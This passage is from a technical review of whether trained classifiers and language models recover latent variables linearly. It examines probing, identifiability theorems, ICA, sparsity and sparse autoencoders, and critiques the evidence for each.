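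*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a statistical test to compare a trained network's score with the scores of many randomly reinitialised copies. Linear probes on the layers of the pretrained language model BERT predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative much better than guessing, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. In a test of spatial knowledge, the final layers clearly outperformed the random copies.

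A probe may also learn the answers itself, and control tasks are designed to detect this. Hewitt and Liang introduced them for language models, as *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts. The experimenter assigns each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If the probe learns them almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones reflects its own ability to learn more than the information in the features. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity. For images, one could assign a random label to each value of a latent variable and check whether the probe can learn those labels.

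A control task cannot replace a comparison with an untrained network. A simple probe may fail on random labels and still predict position from an untrained network, because position was already easy to read from the pixels. Comparing with the untrained network can show that training made a variable easier to read, and the control task can show that the probe didn't simply memorise it, but neither shows that h is linear.

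### Photographs with annotations

In their third experiment, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, a collection of ImageNet photographs that people annotated with yes-or-no factors, such as whether the pose or the background stands out. They fitted linear decoders for these factors to the features of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet images, and included both an untrained network and raw pixels as baselines.

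The paper concludes that the features "permit linear decoding of proxy factors of variation". This is more careful than its claim about the computer-drawn pictures, since "proxy" means that the annotations only stand in for the true latent variables.

The test is even weaker when the factors are binary. Suppose an annotator records only whether the object is to the right of centre. A network whose feature is p³ separates the two groups as well as one whose feature is p, because both features are positive on the right and negative on the left. Even perfect accuracy in decoding a binary factor therefore doesn't show whether h is linear or stretches the variable.

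A classifier can also represent a factor because the factor is correlated with the labels. Photographs of boats usually have water in the background, so the class probabilities alone would help a probe recognise water. If a factor doesn't affect the labels, information about it may lie in directions that the head ignores, where the theorem allows any function of the input. A comparison with an untrained network can show that training on ImageNet made a factor easier to decode, but not which of these explanations is right.

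*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) makes it more plausible that networks learn about variables outside their task. It compares convolutional networks trained to classify objects with ones trained to estimate an object's position and pose. The two kinds of network learned similar but not identical representations, which were most alike in the early and middle layers. The theorem, however, concerns the last layer before the logits, where training on different tasks had more opportunity to make the representations differ.

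### Predicting the features from the latent variables

As in the first section, one can test whether h is linear by regressing the features on the latent variables. The resulting score, which Kutluozen and colleagues call reverse predictivity, is the share of the features' total variance that a linear function of z can explain. It is 1 if h is exactly linear or affine, and low if most of the variance comes from curvature or from other properties of the picture, even when an ordinary linear probe is perfect.

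In their simulation with two latent variables, the untrained network had a reverse R² of about 0.2 at large widths, although its ordinary R² was close to 1. They also trained the network to report the latent variables through a linear readout. With 1,024 features, the reverse R² was 0.99 with strong weight decay and 0.78 without it, while the ordinary R² was 1.000 in both cases. Their explanation is that reading a variable from a direction in which the features barely vary takes large readout weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so the network gives the variable more of the features' total variance.

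Intermediate scores are harder to interpret than these extremes because the reverse R² depends on the scale of the features. Suppose the position p is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the two features are p and p²/10. The reverse R² is then 0.997. If the second feature is 10p² instead, the score falls to 0.04. This only rescales one feature, and a head can compensate by changing a weight, so the classifier's predictions can stay the same. An ordinary probe has an R² of 1 in both cases.

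Kutluozen and colleagues partly address this by computing an upper limit on each network's score. If r latent variables vary independently, a linear function of them can explain at most the variance in the r leading principal components of the features. Dividing the score by this limit makes networks with differently spread features easier to compare, but the result still depends on scale.

They applied the measure to SVG-World, a set of rendered scenes with four people and two animals. A vector with 20 active entries, 12 of them positions, determines each scene. The same vectors produce scenes in two visual styles, one underwater and one resembling a western. In the underwater style, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling and an untrained copy reached 5%.

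The comparison also included DeiT-B/16, a transformer trained by ordinary supervised classification. In it and the five other pretrained transformers, the reverse R² was 0.145 to 0.235 higher than in their untrained counterparts. For a ResNet-50 the difference was 0.105. After training, positions thus explained more of the features' variance, but still far from all of it. Within the DINOv3 family, ordinary decoding improved with size, from an R² of 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A larger model can apparently represent positions more accurately even though they explain a smaller share of its features' variance.

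The results are less clear on the older benchmarks, dSprites and MPI3D (pictures of objects on a robot arm). There, the pretrained model did better than its untrained counterpart in ordinary decoding but worse in reverse predictivity. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that the untrained models' features vary in only a few directions on these benchmarks, and that the result sometimes depends on how one encodes the factors as numbers.

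These scores are evidence against the idea that pretrained networks consist mainly of linear copies of the variables people choose to probe, but they do not refute the theorem on classifiers. The theorem allows features to vary arbitrarily in directions that the head ignores, and all of that variation lowers the reverse R². The people's skin colours and the directions they face also lower it, because the regression includes only the positions. There is also no reason to think that ImageNet labels depend log-linearly on the positions of people and animals in a cartoon.

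A reverse regression could test the theorem if it predicted a classifier's log-odds instead of its whole feature vector, because the log-odds don't depend on the feature directions that the head ignores. If the true posterior is log-linear and the classifier is optimal, a linear function of all the latent variables on which the labels depend, plus a constant, will predict each log-odds exactly. A poor fit would mean that the posterior is not log-linear or that training stopped short of the optimum. Distinguishing these causes requires the true label probabilities, which would be known for the artificial dSprites labels suggested above.

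The two styles of SVG-World have different generators but the same latent variables. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a probe to DINOv3 on pictures in one style and tested it on the other. The correlation between predicted and actual positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and for an untrained model from 0.51 to 0.23. The directions that encode position therefore partly survive the change of style. The probe's raw predictions in the new style were far worse than guessing the mean, so the scale of those directions does not survive. After recalibration on half of the new pictures, the R² was 0.16 when transferring one way and 0.31 the other way.

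## Do the results reach hidden layers and language models?

The theorems so far concern the features just before the logits, but people also fit linear probes to earlier layers. Let u(x) be the output of a hidden layer, and let k stand for all the layers between it and the head, so that f(x) = k(u(x)). The log-odds of class a against class b are then (w_a − w_b)·k(u(x)). These log-odds are linear in f(x) but usually not in u(x), so we can't solve for u(x) as we did for f(x).

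Sevetlidis's example of a head that takes the cube root of a feature also applies to hidden layers. One network's hidden layer could represent an object's position as p and another's as p³. If the second network's next layers took the cube root, both networks would have the same features f(x), predictions and loss. The same is true of any other invertible change to the hidden layer that the later layers can undo. The hidden layer must still contain the information needed for the log-odds, but the theorems don't determine how it represents that information.

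Real layers cannot undo every change exactly. For example, a layer that multiplies by a matrix and sets negative values to zero cannot compute a cube root exactly, although several wide layers can approximate one. A guarantee for hidden layers therefore needs an assumption about the layers that follow, which the proofs for the last layer did not need.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

In 2020, Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and recorded the features just before the final linear layer, along with the outputs of three earlier layers. For each of these four layers, they reduced each model's features to their 16, 64, 256 or 768 leading principal components, then compared every pair of models by canonical correlation. The last of the four layers was much more similar across models than the earlier three.

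The theorem only loosely predicts the similarity of the last layers, because it requires models to have equal predictions and equal numbers of features. The four models have between 768 and 1,600 features and differ in how well they predict text. If a larger model uses more than 768 directions to make its predictions, the smallest model cannot match those predictions exactly.

The theorem makes no prediction about the earlier layers, so their lower similarity doesn't test it. The way the layers were compared could also explain the difference. The models range from 12 to 48 layers, so it isn't obvious which middle layers to compare. Keeping only the leading principal components can also hide a linear relation, because a linear map can stretch some directions and so change which ones have the most variance.

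Roeder and colleagues also trained two small word-prediction models, each with two features, on a large collection of sentences. A single matrix mapped one model's features roughly onto the other's. This experiment is closer to the theorem's setting because the models had the same width and a large vocabulary, but it again covers only the last layer.

### When later layers preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues offer a theorem for hidden layers. In their definition of near-identifiability, from the first section, the tolerance ε limits the largest distance between matched features over all inputs, except for a set with zero probability. This is stricter than limiting the average distance. For hidden layers, the permitted maps are rigid, meaning rotations, reflections and shifts.

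The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every optimal network has the same outputs k(u(x)).
- The hidden features fill a bounded convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it.
- The later layers k are smooth and injective, and they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L.

The proof compares two optimal networks, with hidden features u and u′ and later layers k and k′.

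1. The outputs are equal, so k(u(x)) = k′(u′(x)). Since k′ is injective, u′(x) = T(u(x)), where T applies k and then the inverse of k′.
2. Each of these two steps changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)². Because the regions are convex, one can add up small steps along a straight line, and the same limit holds for large distances.
3. If Δ is the largest distance between two hidden feature vectors, T changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ.
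4. An earlier result in geometry shows that a map which nearly preserves all distances lies close to a rigid map. Here the error is at most c·√(2L + L²)·Δ, where c depends only on the number of hidden features.

If L = 0, the hidden features of the two networks are therefore the same up to a rigid map. For larger L, the bound is very loose. With three hidden features, c is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the later layers would have to preserve distances to within 0.14%. c also grows with the number of features.

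The true error can be much smaller than the bound. If a single hidden feature ranges over an interval of length 1 and L = 0.1, the slope of T lies between 0.83 and 1.21. The best rigid map is then off by at most about 0.11, whereas the bound is 1.15.

### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem fits autoencoders best. A masked autoencoder receives a picture with some patches hidden and is trained to reconstruct the whole picture. Under squared error, the best reconstruction is the average of all pictures compatible with the visible patches. Every optimal network outputs this average, so the first assumption holds. If the decoder meets the other assumptions, the theorem covers the encoder's output even when the reconstruction is imperfect.

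Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to earlier layers of classifiers and language models, but their proof for these layers has a gap. They treat the features before the logits as the outputs, and optimal training determines these features only up to an invertible linear map. The simplest counterexample has no later layers, so u(x) = f(x) and L = 0. The theorem would then imply that the features of two optimal classifiers always differ by a rigid map, but they can also differ by a stretch, because the head can compensate for it.

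The argument still fails if we allow linear maps instead of rigid ones. Suppose a weather vane always points within the northern half of the circle, and one network's hidden layer holds the vane's angle θ. The later layers turn θ into the features (cos θ, sin θ), which preserves small distances. A second network has the features (2 cos θ, sin θ) and halves the first entry of every weight vector, so it makes the same predictions. Its hidden layer could hold the distance travelled along the half ellipse that these features trace, so that its later layers also preserve small distances. This distance changes twice as fast with the angle when the vane points north as when it points east, so the second network's hidden feature is not a linear function of θ.

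Treating the centred logits as the outputs closes the gap, because models with equal predictions have equal centred logits. But then the layers from u(x) to the logits, including the head, must be injective and nearly preserve distances, which is unlikely in ordinary classifiers. The first stage of a ResNet-18 turns a standard image into about 200,000 numbers, while the features before the logits have only 512. A smooth map from a 200,000-dimensional region to 512 dimensions cannot be injective, so the hidden features would have to lie in a flat region of far fewer dimensions. Neural collapse also makes the assumption less plausible, because it moves the features of same-class images closer together.

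Language models meet the assumptions even less well. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many texts, so its hidden features are separate points and do not fill a convex region. One would have to treat a dense cloud of points as continuous. The attention layers also make the final features at one position depend on the hidden states at earlier positions, so k has to take the states at all positions together.

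### Residual connections and normalisation

Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work on regularisation, normalisation and residual connections to argue that later layers might preserve distances. A residual block adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most a tenth as much as the input does, the block changes distances by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. But twelve such blocks in a row could shrink distances to 28% of their original size or stretch them to 314%, far outside the range where the bound is informative. Residual connections therefore help only if the blocks change distances very little or their effects cancel.

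Many language models normalise the last hidden state before applying the head, dividing it by its overall size. This discards its length, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) lead to the same predictions. If two such models make the same predictions, the ratio between the lengths of their last hidden states could still vary from text to text. In these models, the agreement theorem applies only to the hidden state after normalisation.

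After this step, normalisation makes the agreement between two models stricter. The learned scale factors that usually follow normalisation can count as part of the head, so the features all have the same length. As in DIET with fixed-length features, the matrix relating the two models can then only rotate or reflect, unless the features lie in a special subset of the sphere.

### Tests on trained networks

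Nelson and colleagues first tested their theorem on pairs of autoencoders with two hidden features, trained on handwritten digits. All weight matrices were orthogonal, so only the activation functions could distort distances. As the activation functions became closer to linear, the hidden features of the two networks agreed more closely up to a rigid map, but the networks' reconstructions got worse. The result supports the theorem in a setting designed for it, but does not show that useful networks preserve distances.

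They then compared pairs of larger pretrained networks. For each pair, they fitted two maps from one network's features to the other's, a rigid map with an overall change of scale and an unrestricted linear map. The errors below are average distances divided by the largest distance between any two feature vectors.

| Pair | Features compared | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia-160M language models | Before the logits | 0.150 | 0.131 |
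| Two masked autoencoders | Encoder output, averaged over patches | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Two other masked autoencoders | The same | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| Two ResNet-18 classifiers | Before the logits | 0.206 | 0.175 |

No row in the table covers an earlier layer of a classifier or language model. Only the autoencoder experiments test the theorem on hidden layers, and they average over patches, which discards much of the hidden state.

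The results also do not quite match the theory. It predicts a nearly rigid relation for masked autoencoders, but allowing a general linear map reduced the error by more than half in both pairs. For language models, a rigid map did almost as well as a general linear one, although the older theorem guarantees only a linear relation. Normalisation before the head may be part of the reason.

These errors are hard to convert into the measures used elsewhere. In high-dimensional Gaussian data, a typical point's distance from the mean is about 0.7 times the largest distance, so an error of 0.131 would leave about 3.5% of the variance unexplained. If a few outliers made the largest distance five times the typical one, the same error would leave about 43% unexplained. The researchers also fitted and tested the maps on the same data, which favours the linear map because it has more free parameters.

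### A language model as a classifier

A language model takes the text so far as its input x and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the head has one weight vector per token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and at most 1,600 features, so it can easily meet the diversity condition that many image classifiers fail.

A language model may have too few features to represent the true log-odds of the tokens. In that case, by Zhou and Klindt's second theorem, its best features are usually nonlinear functions of the latent variables.

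Nelson and colleagues argue that optimal models can agree even when none of them matches the true probabilities. Their proof shows that each text has a single best feature vector for given class vectors, but different class vectors may be equally good. For example, suppose the weather vane has three equally common kinds of weather and the classifier has only one feature. The kinds of weather are interchangeable, so rotating an optimal classifier by 120° and relabelling its classes to match gives another optimal classifier. One feature can vary the logits along only one line, and the relabelling changes this line, so the two classifiers make different predictions. Whether language models agree when they are too small to match the true probabilities therefore has to be tested empirically.

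### Which linear properties equivalent models share

Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text s. A language model answers by assigning probabilities to "yes" and "no" as the next token. Marconato and colleagues ask when a linear probe could predict this answer from f(s), the features the model computes from s alone.

They say that a model represents the question linearly if

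f(sq) = A_q f(s) + a_q

for every text s, with a matrix A_q and a vector a_q that depend only on the question. The equation has to hold only in the feature directions that distinguish the possible answers. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are then (w_yes − w_no)·(A_q f(s) + a_q), which is linear in f(s) apart from a constant. A probe with the weights A_qᵀ(w_yes − w_no) and a suitable intercept therefore reproduces the model's answer.

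Now take a second model with the same predictions. If both models have the same number of features and meet the diversity condition, f′(s) = B f(s) for some invertible matrix B. The same matrix works for every text, including sq, so

f′(sq) = B A_q B⁻¹ f′(s) + B a_q

and the second model represents the question linearly too. The property thus holds in all such models or in none. Marconato and colleagues prove this without the diversity condition and for models of different widths, provided that the property involves only the parts of the features and class vectors that affect predictions.

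If diversity holds, the features are linear functions of the log-odds, so we can say when the probe exists without mentioning features. It exists exactly when the log-odds of "yes" after the question are a fixed weighted sum of the log-odds of tokens directly after the text, plus a constant. For instance, the log-odds of "yes" might always equal twice the log-odds of "and" against "und". Models with the same predictions must share any such regularity. The theorem does not explain why a model would have one, which Marconato and colleagues leave to future work.

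In language models, the difference between the class vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is often roughly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". If two such differences are exactly parallel in the part of the space that affects predictions, the log-odds between one pair of words are a fixed multiple of the log-odds between the other pair, whatever text comes before. Outside that part, the differences may be parallel in one model but not in another that makes the same predictions.

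Yet researchers often find parallel differences in principal component plots, which show the directions of greatest variance whether or not the head uses them. Large distortions in the directions the head ignores would dominate such plots, so Marconato and colleagues infer that these distortions are small in the models people have examined. They suggest that those models may happen to meet the diversity condition, or that training may favour such solutions.

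These results concern agreement between models. A probe that reproduces a model's "yes" answers also reproduces its errors, so if the model misclassifies Dutch as English, the probe does too. The theorem is supported by its proof, but it assumes equal predictions, which is an idealisation for trained language models. Some continuations may also never occur in real text, in which case no softmax model can match the true distribution exactly, as with noiseless labels.

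### Recovering the concepts behind a text

Proving that a language model recovers the true latent variables requires assumptions about how text is generated. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts c, such as a text's topic or sentiment, generate both the text so far x and the next token y. The concepts may influence one another in any way, and the text need not determine them uniquely. But once the concepts are known, the next token must not depend on the text so far. This is a strong requirement. For example, "York" is likely after "New" because of that particular word, so the concepts would have to include details as specific as the last word.

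Their theorem states that the features of an optimal language model are approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the logarithm of the probability of every possible combination of concepts, given the text. The main steps are as follows.

1. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y) for every combination c that is possible given x and y.
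2. Average both sides over c, with weights p(c | y). The first term on the right becomes a constant for each token, and the second becomes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities in the bracket.
3. Subtract the same equation for a reference token. The left-hand side is now a log-odds, which an optimal model represents as (w_y − w_y₀)·f(x).
4. Under the diversity condition, the equations for enough tokens can be solved for f(x).

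The remaining term, the average of log p(c | x, y), also depends on the text. To make its contribution small, Liu and colleagues assume that the text and next token together almost determine the concepts. They also assume that the tokens used in step 4 imply nearly the same distribution over concepts, and that swapping one of these tokens for another hardly changes log p(c | x, y) for any c.

The last assumption removes most of the theorem's content. Suppose there are two topics, sport and politics, and two possible next tokens, "ball" and "vote". "Ball" has probability 0.8 in texts about sport and 0.2 in texts about politics, and "vote" has the reverse. If both topics are equally common, the theorem's formula for the log-odds of "ball" against "vote" is 0.6 times the log-odds of sport given the text.

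| Probability of sport given the text | True log-odds of "ball" | Log-odds from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 1.35 | 2.76 |
| 0.999 | 1.38 | 4.14 |

The true log-odds level off at ln 4, or 1.39, because even a text that is certainly about sport continues with "vote" a fifth of the time. An optimal feature levels off too, so it isn't a linear function of the topics' log-probabilities. The approximation is worst for the clearest texts, even though those texts nearly determine the concepts.

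The theorem excludes this example because "ball" and "vote" are too informative about the topic. By step 1, if swapping two tokens changes log p(c | x, y) by at most δ for every c, the log-odds between those tokens can vary by at most about 2δ across texts. The allowed error is then about as large as the variation the formula is meant to explain, and a constant would fit almost as well. Liu and colleagues also state that the formula is exact when the text and next token completely determine the concepts, but every other combination of concepts then has probability zero, so the formula contains infinite logarithms.

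Even if the formula held, a linear probe might not be able to recover the concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so a matrix A that maps their log-probabilities to a few thousand features is not invertible. A probe might still recover a single concept, depending on A.

Liu and colleagues report that their results on simulated data and on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families are consistent with their theory. Only simulations can test the formula directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the concepts behind real text. Successful probes on real models are evidence that the features encode human-labeled concepts, but many processes besides the one in the theorem could produce such features.

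## Can individual latent variables be separated from the linear mixture?

If a classifier recovers the latent variables only up to a linear map, each of its features is usually a mixture of several latent variables. Suppose the drawing program's labels depend on position p and size s, and an optimal classifier has the features p + s and p − s. The first feature rises by the same amount whether the object moves one unit to the right or grows by one unit. A second classifier with the features p and s can make the same predictions.

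Fitting new linear heads doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that a head fitted by maximum likelihood makes the same predictions from either set of features if the best fit is unique. To separate p from s, we therefore need an assumption that holds for p and s but fails for their mixtures.

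### Independent latent variables

Suppose p and s are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The points (p, s) then fill a square, and the features (p + s, p − s) fill a larger square rotated by 45 degrees. These features are uncorrelated but not independent. For example, when p + s is 2, both p and s must be 1, so p − s must be 0.

Linear ICA searches for the rotation that removes this dependence. One way is to choose coordinates that are as far from Gaussian as possible, because sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. For example, excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for p and −0.6 for p + s. If the mixture also stretches the cloud, the first step is whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This leaves only a rotation or reflection to find.

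In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to networks trained on labels. In their model, the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, the labels are answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the log-odds of each answer are a weighted sum of the latent variables. They prove that with as many questions as latent variables, a network recovers each variable up to order and scale if its features are mutually independent and it reaches the lowest possible loss. At that loss, the features are an invertible linear mixture of the latent variables, and the only such mixtures with independent components are reorderings and rescalings. In practice, they train the network normally and then apply linear ICA to its features.

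Most earlier nonlinear ICA methods assumed instead that the latent variables are independent once the label is known. That assumption fails here. If large values of p + s make the label "disc" likely, discs with a small p tend to have a large s, even though p and s are independent over all pictures.

Ahuja and colleagues also treat the case of a single question, whose log-odds determine only one weighted sum of the latent variables. Recovering the individual variables therefore requires further assumptions. The weighted latent variables must all have the same distribution, with a polynomial log-density, and the generator and the network must also satisfy certain restrictions.

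One cannot simply add ICA to the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, because ICA requires independent components. The theorem's latent vectors lie on a sphere, so their components are never independent. The log-linear version allows independent components but doesn't guarantee them.

Nelson and colleagues prove that ICA tolerates small discrepancies between models. If the features of any two optimal models agree up to a linear map with an error of at most ε, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to order and sign with an error of at most Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the covariance of the features and on the measure of non-Gaussianity. The theorem only guarantees that the models agree with each other, and they can agree on axes that don't match the true latent variables.

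In their tests on pretrained networks, ICA had a moderate effect. For the two ResNet-18 classifiers from the last section, matching single features left an average error of 0.382. ICA, which needs no knowledge of the other network, reduced this to 0.312, closing 40% of the gap to the error of the best rigid map. It closed 25% of the gap for the Pythia language models, and 59% and 38% for the two pairs of masked autoencoders.

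Nelson and colleagues also prove that autoencoders recover the true latent variables, but only if the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly and the generator nearly preserves distances. They applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders on four image benchmarks and scored the extent to which each feature encoded a single latent variable, from 0 to 1. ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on Shapes3D, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a real robot arm.

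### Many tasks that each use few latent variables

Lachapelle and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with one about the tasks. Suppose the log-odds in one task depend only on p and those in another only on s. Each task's head then uses one feature if the features are p and s, but both if they are p + s and p − s, because p is half the sum of those two features and s is half their difference. Mixing the latent variables therefore makes the heads less sparse.

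The theorem considers infinitely many tasks that share an encoder, each with its own linear head. Each head may use no more features than the number of latent variables its task depends on. Under this restriction, every encoder that minimises the loss recovers the latent variables up to order and scale. The latent variables may be correlated, and the image must determine the variables that predict the labels, but not the other factors that produced it.

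The tasks must vary enough in which variables they use. If every task depended on both p and s, the features p + s and p − s would also meet the restriction, since no task would need more than two features. The task weights matter too. If no task used p or s alone, and every task that used both depended on either p + s or p − s, the mixed features would be sparser than the true variables. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the task weights have zero probability of lying along special directions like these.

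An ordinary classifier doesn't meet this theorem's conditions, because it has one task and one head, and nothing in its training limits how many features each class uses. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore developed a training method that adds a sparsity penalty on the heads. This method separated the latent variables on tasks they built from 3D Shapes. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) also uses sparse and shared features to separate latent variables.

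Separated features can also help with later tasks, but only in some conditions. In a simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, a linear regression with a sparsity penalty predicted better from separated features than from mixed ones when only 5% of the latent variables mattered and there were very few examples. The advantage disappeared with more examples.

### Non-negative features with low energy

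Many networks pass their features through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Zhou and Klindt prove in Theorem 4.3 that non-negative features can correspond to single latent variables if the network also keeps the average squared length of the feature vector (its energy) low.

The theorem uses the model with exponential distributions, in which the latent variables are non-negative and independent within each class. It requires equal numbers of features, latent variables and effective dimensions. It also fixes the total within-class variance of the features, because otherwise the network could lower its energy indefinitely by shrinking all its features and enlarging the head. The proof has four steps.

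1. With no spare features, every optimal encoder has the form h(z) = Az, with A invertible.
2. No entry of A is negative. If one were, making the corresponding latent variable large and the others zero would produce a negative feature.
3. An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean. The energy therefore equals twice the fixed variance plus a cross term for every pair of latent variables that share a feature. None of the cross terms can be negative.
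4. The energy is lowest when all cross terms vanish, so each feature contains only one latent variable. Since A is invertible, no two features contain the same one.

Neither condition is enough by itself. Take a single class in which p and s are exponential with mean 1, and scale each set of features so that its total variance is 2.

| Features | Ever negative? | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| p and s | No | 4 |
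| 0.82(p + s) and 0.82s | No | 5.33 |
| 0.71(p + s) and 0.71(p − s) | Yes | 4 |

The second mixture is non-negative but has too much energy. The third is a rotation of p and s, so it has the same energy. Only the requirement that features be non-negative excludes it.

Zhou and Klindt suggest that the theorem may explain "grandmother cells", nerve cells that respond to one specific concept, such as one in a human brain that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The condition on dimensions is hard for image classifiers to meet. ResNet-50 has non-negative features, but more than twice as many as the largest effective dimension that ImageNet's classes allow.

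In simulations with five latent variables, networks were slow to learn aligned features. Without weight decay, only three of ten runs reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.90 within a million training steps. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten did, half of them within about 133,500 steps. Offsets between classes also harmed alignment more than they harmed linear recovery. They lowered the MCC from 0.994 to 0.662 for a head without biases, but only to 0.962 for one with biases.

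The simulations test the theorem less directly than they seem to. Networks whose features could be negative still reached an MCC of 0.968 with weight decay. The energy argument doesn't explain this result. The weight penalty doesn't either, because rotating the features leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The optimiser adjusts each weight separately, so it may itself favour features aligned with the axes.

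In the other result, the MCC fell to 0.049 when Zhou and Klindt gave each latent variable a random sign, which they count as a failure of alignment. But the sign is then unrelated to the class, so the log-odds depend only on each variable's absolute value. An optimal network could represent every absolute value in a separate feature and still have an MCC near 0, because |z| and z are uncorrelated when both signs are equally likely.

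### Sparse latent variables

The approaches so far assign one feature to each latent variable. If only a few latent variables are active in any one picture, a network can represent more of them than it has features. Zhou and Klindt's Theorem 4.4 treats this case with compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

Suppose there are three latent variables, but the labels depend on them only through two weighted sums, given by the matrix

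A* = [1 0 1; 0 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The measurements are z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. If at most one latent variable is non-zero in each picture, these two numbers determine all three. The measurements (2, 0) can only come from z₁ = 2, and (2, 2) only from z₃ = 2.

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Here no two columns are parallel, but the third is the sum of the first two, so the spark is 3. If at most k latent variables are active at once, the theorem requires a spark greater than 2k, because two pictures with k active variables each can differ in up to 2k variables, and the matrix must not map this difference to zero. A spark of 3 is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2, where the measurements (2, 2) could also come from z₁ = z₂ = 2. If the third column were (2, 0), the spark would be 2, and even with k = 1 the measurements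 (2, 0) could come from either z₁ = 2 or z₃ = 1.

The theorem states that an optimal classifier also has this property. The part of its features that the head uses is Az, where A is A* multiplied by a matrix that loses no information. The columns of A therefore have the same linear dependencies as those of A*, so z is the only vector with at most k non-zero entries that produces the observed features.

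Computing z from the features requires the matrix A. Zhou and Klindt write that sparse coding can recover z from the features and the head, but these don't determine A because the true class vectors are also unknown. They simulated 16 latent variables and eight features, with one, two or three latent variables active at a time. A sparse regression that was given A recovered the latent variables almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which had to find A from the features alone, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active variable and did markedly worse with more. The encoder in this simulation was a single matrix applied to z, so it was linear by construction.

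Even when A is known, a unique sparse solution may be hard to find. Practical methods usually minimise the sum of the absolute values of z's entries rather than the number of non-zero entries. If the third column of A were (0.1, 0.1), the features (0.1, 0.1) would have the sparse solution z₃ = 1. The usual method would instead return z₁ = z₂ = 0.1, because those absolute values add up to 0.2 rather than 1. A stricter requirement, the null space property, rules this out, and Zhou and Klindt prove that A also has this property whenever A* does.

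### What follows for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the dictionary method that revealed the weekday circles in GPT-2. Zhou and Klindt say that their theorem explains why such autoencoders work. The theorem explains how a small set of features can hold a larger set of sparse latent variables without losing any. A sparse autoencoder needs this to find the variables, but the theorem doesn't show that the autoencoder will find them.

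A standard sparse autoencoder can fail to find the sparse solution even when that solution is unique, because it computes each activation in one step, as ReLU(w·f + b), where f is the feature vector. In the example above, the activation for z₃ would have to be positive for the features (t, t) and zero for (t, 0) and (0, t), for every positive t. The last two conditions require b and both entries of w to be zero or negative, but then the activation for (t, t) is also zero, so no choice of w and b works. A top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the K largest activations, can solve this example with K = 1 and the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71).

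The theorem also assumes that the true latent variables are sparse. A sparse autoencoder's training rewards sparsity, so it returns a sparse description even if the true variables are not sparse. Researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders to hidden layers, but the theorem covers only the part of the last layer that the head uses.

### Comparing neurons across networks and brains

Nobody knows the true latent variables behind photographs or text, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction on real networks. If two systems each assign single latent variables to single neurons, a neuron that responds to one clear concept in one system should have a counterpart in the other. They used an automatic measure of interpretability to score how consistent the inputs that excite a neuron are, then found the neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other system.

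In all twelve comparisons between four vision models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs (each pair was compared in both directions), the more interpretable neurons had closer counterparts in the other model. The relation was weaker in three language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which Zhou and Klindt tested on 100,000 common words. In recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images, the correlation between interpretability and similarity was 0.158 for one animal's 110 neurons (p = 0.099) and 0.135 for the other's 58 (p = 0.31). Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, so the abstract's claim that the cortex data validate the theory is too strong.

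The results for artificial networks are clearer, but many explanations other than the theorems would predict them. For instance, a neuron that responds strongly to faces may have a counterpart in another network because faces are common and easy to detect. Zhou and Klindt also derive the prediction from both theorems, but Theorem 4.4 describes networks in which single neurons mix latent variables. Only Theorem 4.3 predicts neurons that each represent one latent variable, and the artificial networks don't meet its conditions. For example, DINOv2, one of the vision models, wasn't trained on labels.

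### Separating known concepts in language models

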